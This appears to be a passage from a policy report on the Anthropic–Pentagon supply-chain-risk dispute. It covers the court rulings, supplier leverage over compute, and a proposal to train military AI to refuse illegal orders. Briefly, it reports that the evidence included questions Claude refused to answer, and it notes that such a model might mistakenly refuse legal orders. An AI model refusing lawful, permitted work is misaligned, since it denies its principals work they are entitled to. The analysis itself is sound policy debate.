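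The Pentagon's argument has support beyond those incidents. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, that the military faces operational uncertainty when a critical AI supplier reserves control over lawful uses. An officer planning an operation needs to know beforehand whether a tool will be available. But a contractual limit that the supplier cannot enforce creates less uncertainty than a remote switch would, and Anthropic's two limits were known in advance.

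National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may let the government use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs, not only against hostile or compromised ones. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

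On 18 November the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled by 20 November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

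Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities, according to a website's account of the interview, Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The exclusions he described are broader than the two restrictions in the California record. According to the same account, CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models in operations against Iran even after the talks collapsed.

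### The four questions applied to AI

The comparisons below between AI suppliers and the military services are this report's inferences from the facts of each case, except for the point about soldiers, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make.

| Question | Army battalion on loan to Central Command | OpenAI's safety team | Anthropic and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the provider refuse? | No | Yes, OpenAI's leaders turned down requests | Yes, but only for future supply |
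| Can it delay, reduce or attach conditions? | Yes, mainly through how and when it prepares the unit | Yes, every quarter | Yes, by contract, with no technical means of enforcement |
| Who settles a dispute? | The Secretary | OpenAI's leaders | The Secretary at first, then the courts |
| Can the user go around the provider? | Sometimes, with another service's forces | Hardly, short of resigning | Yes, by changing to another AI company |

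Anthropic could refuse more openly than any service can, because a service has no veto over the Secretary's orders. But Anthropic's refusal affected only whether it would remain a supplier. Nothing in the public record shows that the company's two limits stopped or changed a military operation.

### Metering and withdrawal

After Anthropic delivered a model, it had no more say over missions than the Army has over a battalion lent to a combatant command. Its position was weaker than the Army's in one respect, because a battalion still depends on the Army for upkeep and eventually returns, whereas a delivered model needs no rest and runs on electricity and chips that the user or a cloud company can provide.

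A company that hosts a command's AI software can restrict its use, a power that neither the Army nor Anthropic had. Suppose Central Command ran its planning software on 10,000 chips in a company's data centre. The company could cut that to 5,000 within minutes, and the command could then run about half as many analyses at once. The company could also raise the price, limit the software to certain hours or shut it off. A service, by contrast, needs a decision from the Secretary to bring home half of a deployed battalion.

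A military customer would have good reason to refuse those terms. In the March memorandum behind the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during warfighting operations, though Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no means of doing so. A company hosting the model in a commercial data centre would have the means. The more effective a host's control, the harder the Pentagon would try to run the model on its own machines, as both host and user.

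### Who settles the dispute

Unlike the Army, which cannot sue the Secretary to keep a battalion at home, an AI company is outside the Secretary's hierarchy. It can criticise the government, decline a contract and sue, as Anthropic did, and a judge can overrule the Secretary.

Courts act more slowly than the military and tend to defer to the government on national security. Judge Lin ruled on 27 August, exactly six months after the announcements at issue, which was as long as Hegseth had allowed for the switch to other suppliers. Earlier in the year, the D.C. Circuit had weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Framing the case this way made the company likely to lose.

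The government can also pressure a company without commanding it, since it may be the company's customer and regulator, and other customers may follow its buying decisions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors relying on Anthropic's models face legal risk while the designation stands. A cloud company with large defence contracts might give in to the Secretary long before a court heard the case.

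If the government trained its own models in its own data centres, the arrangement would look much more like the Pentagon's. An office in charge of compute could object to a deployment, but the President could overrule it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want any such central project to answer to Congress and the courts as well as to the President. The compute office could then appeal to bodies that were not also requesting the compute.

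### Other suppliers and copies

Unlike a commander who needs heavy bombers, the Pentagon could choose among several AI suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon around the time the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. Replacing Claude still took effort, because contractors had built it into their products and the Pentagon had to find and remove it. That gave Anthropic some bargaining power for a few months, but evidently not enough to change the Pentagon's terms.

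Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them cheaply, so a developer who has handed over or published the weights can't ration their use. Chips can be rationed, because two users can't run separate jobs on all of the same chips at the same moment, and new data centres take time to build. A shortage of chips is therefore more like the shortage of aircraft carriers, and the companies that own the largest data centres would be harder to replace than the developer of any one model. But chips aren't specialised the way carriers are. A government that lost access to one company's data centre could buy time in another's, and a model that needed fewer chips would reduce every data centre owner's leverage.

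### Soldiers who can object

Apart from the services' budgets, military leaders are also restrained by their need for people to carry out missions. American soldiers have a duty to disobey a clearly illegal order. If an Army battalion were ordered to fire on peaceful protesters, any of its hundreds of soldiers might refuse, whatever the Army's leaders thought. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that AI would remove this check. If software ran the launchers, a commander would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

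They propose building part of the check into the software by training AI systems to follow the law and refuse orders to break it. Unlike a limit in a contract, this would work without the supplier watching, even if the Pentagon ran the model on its own machines. A user with the weights and enough skill might be able to train this behavior out, so they also want outside auditors to test military systems.

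The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this harder for a company to try alone. It allowed the Secretary to exclude a supplier partly because the way the supplier trained its model could constrain operations, and the evidence included questions that Claude had refused to answer. A model trained to refuse illegal orders might also refuse some legal ones by mistake, and the Secretary could cite those mistakes as a risk. The company would have a better case than Anthropic's, though, because the Pentagon has demanded only lawful uses.
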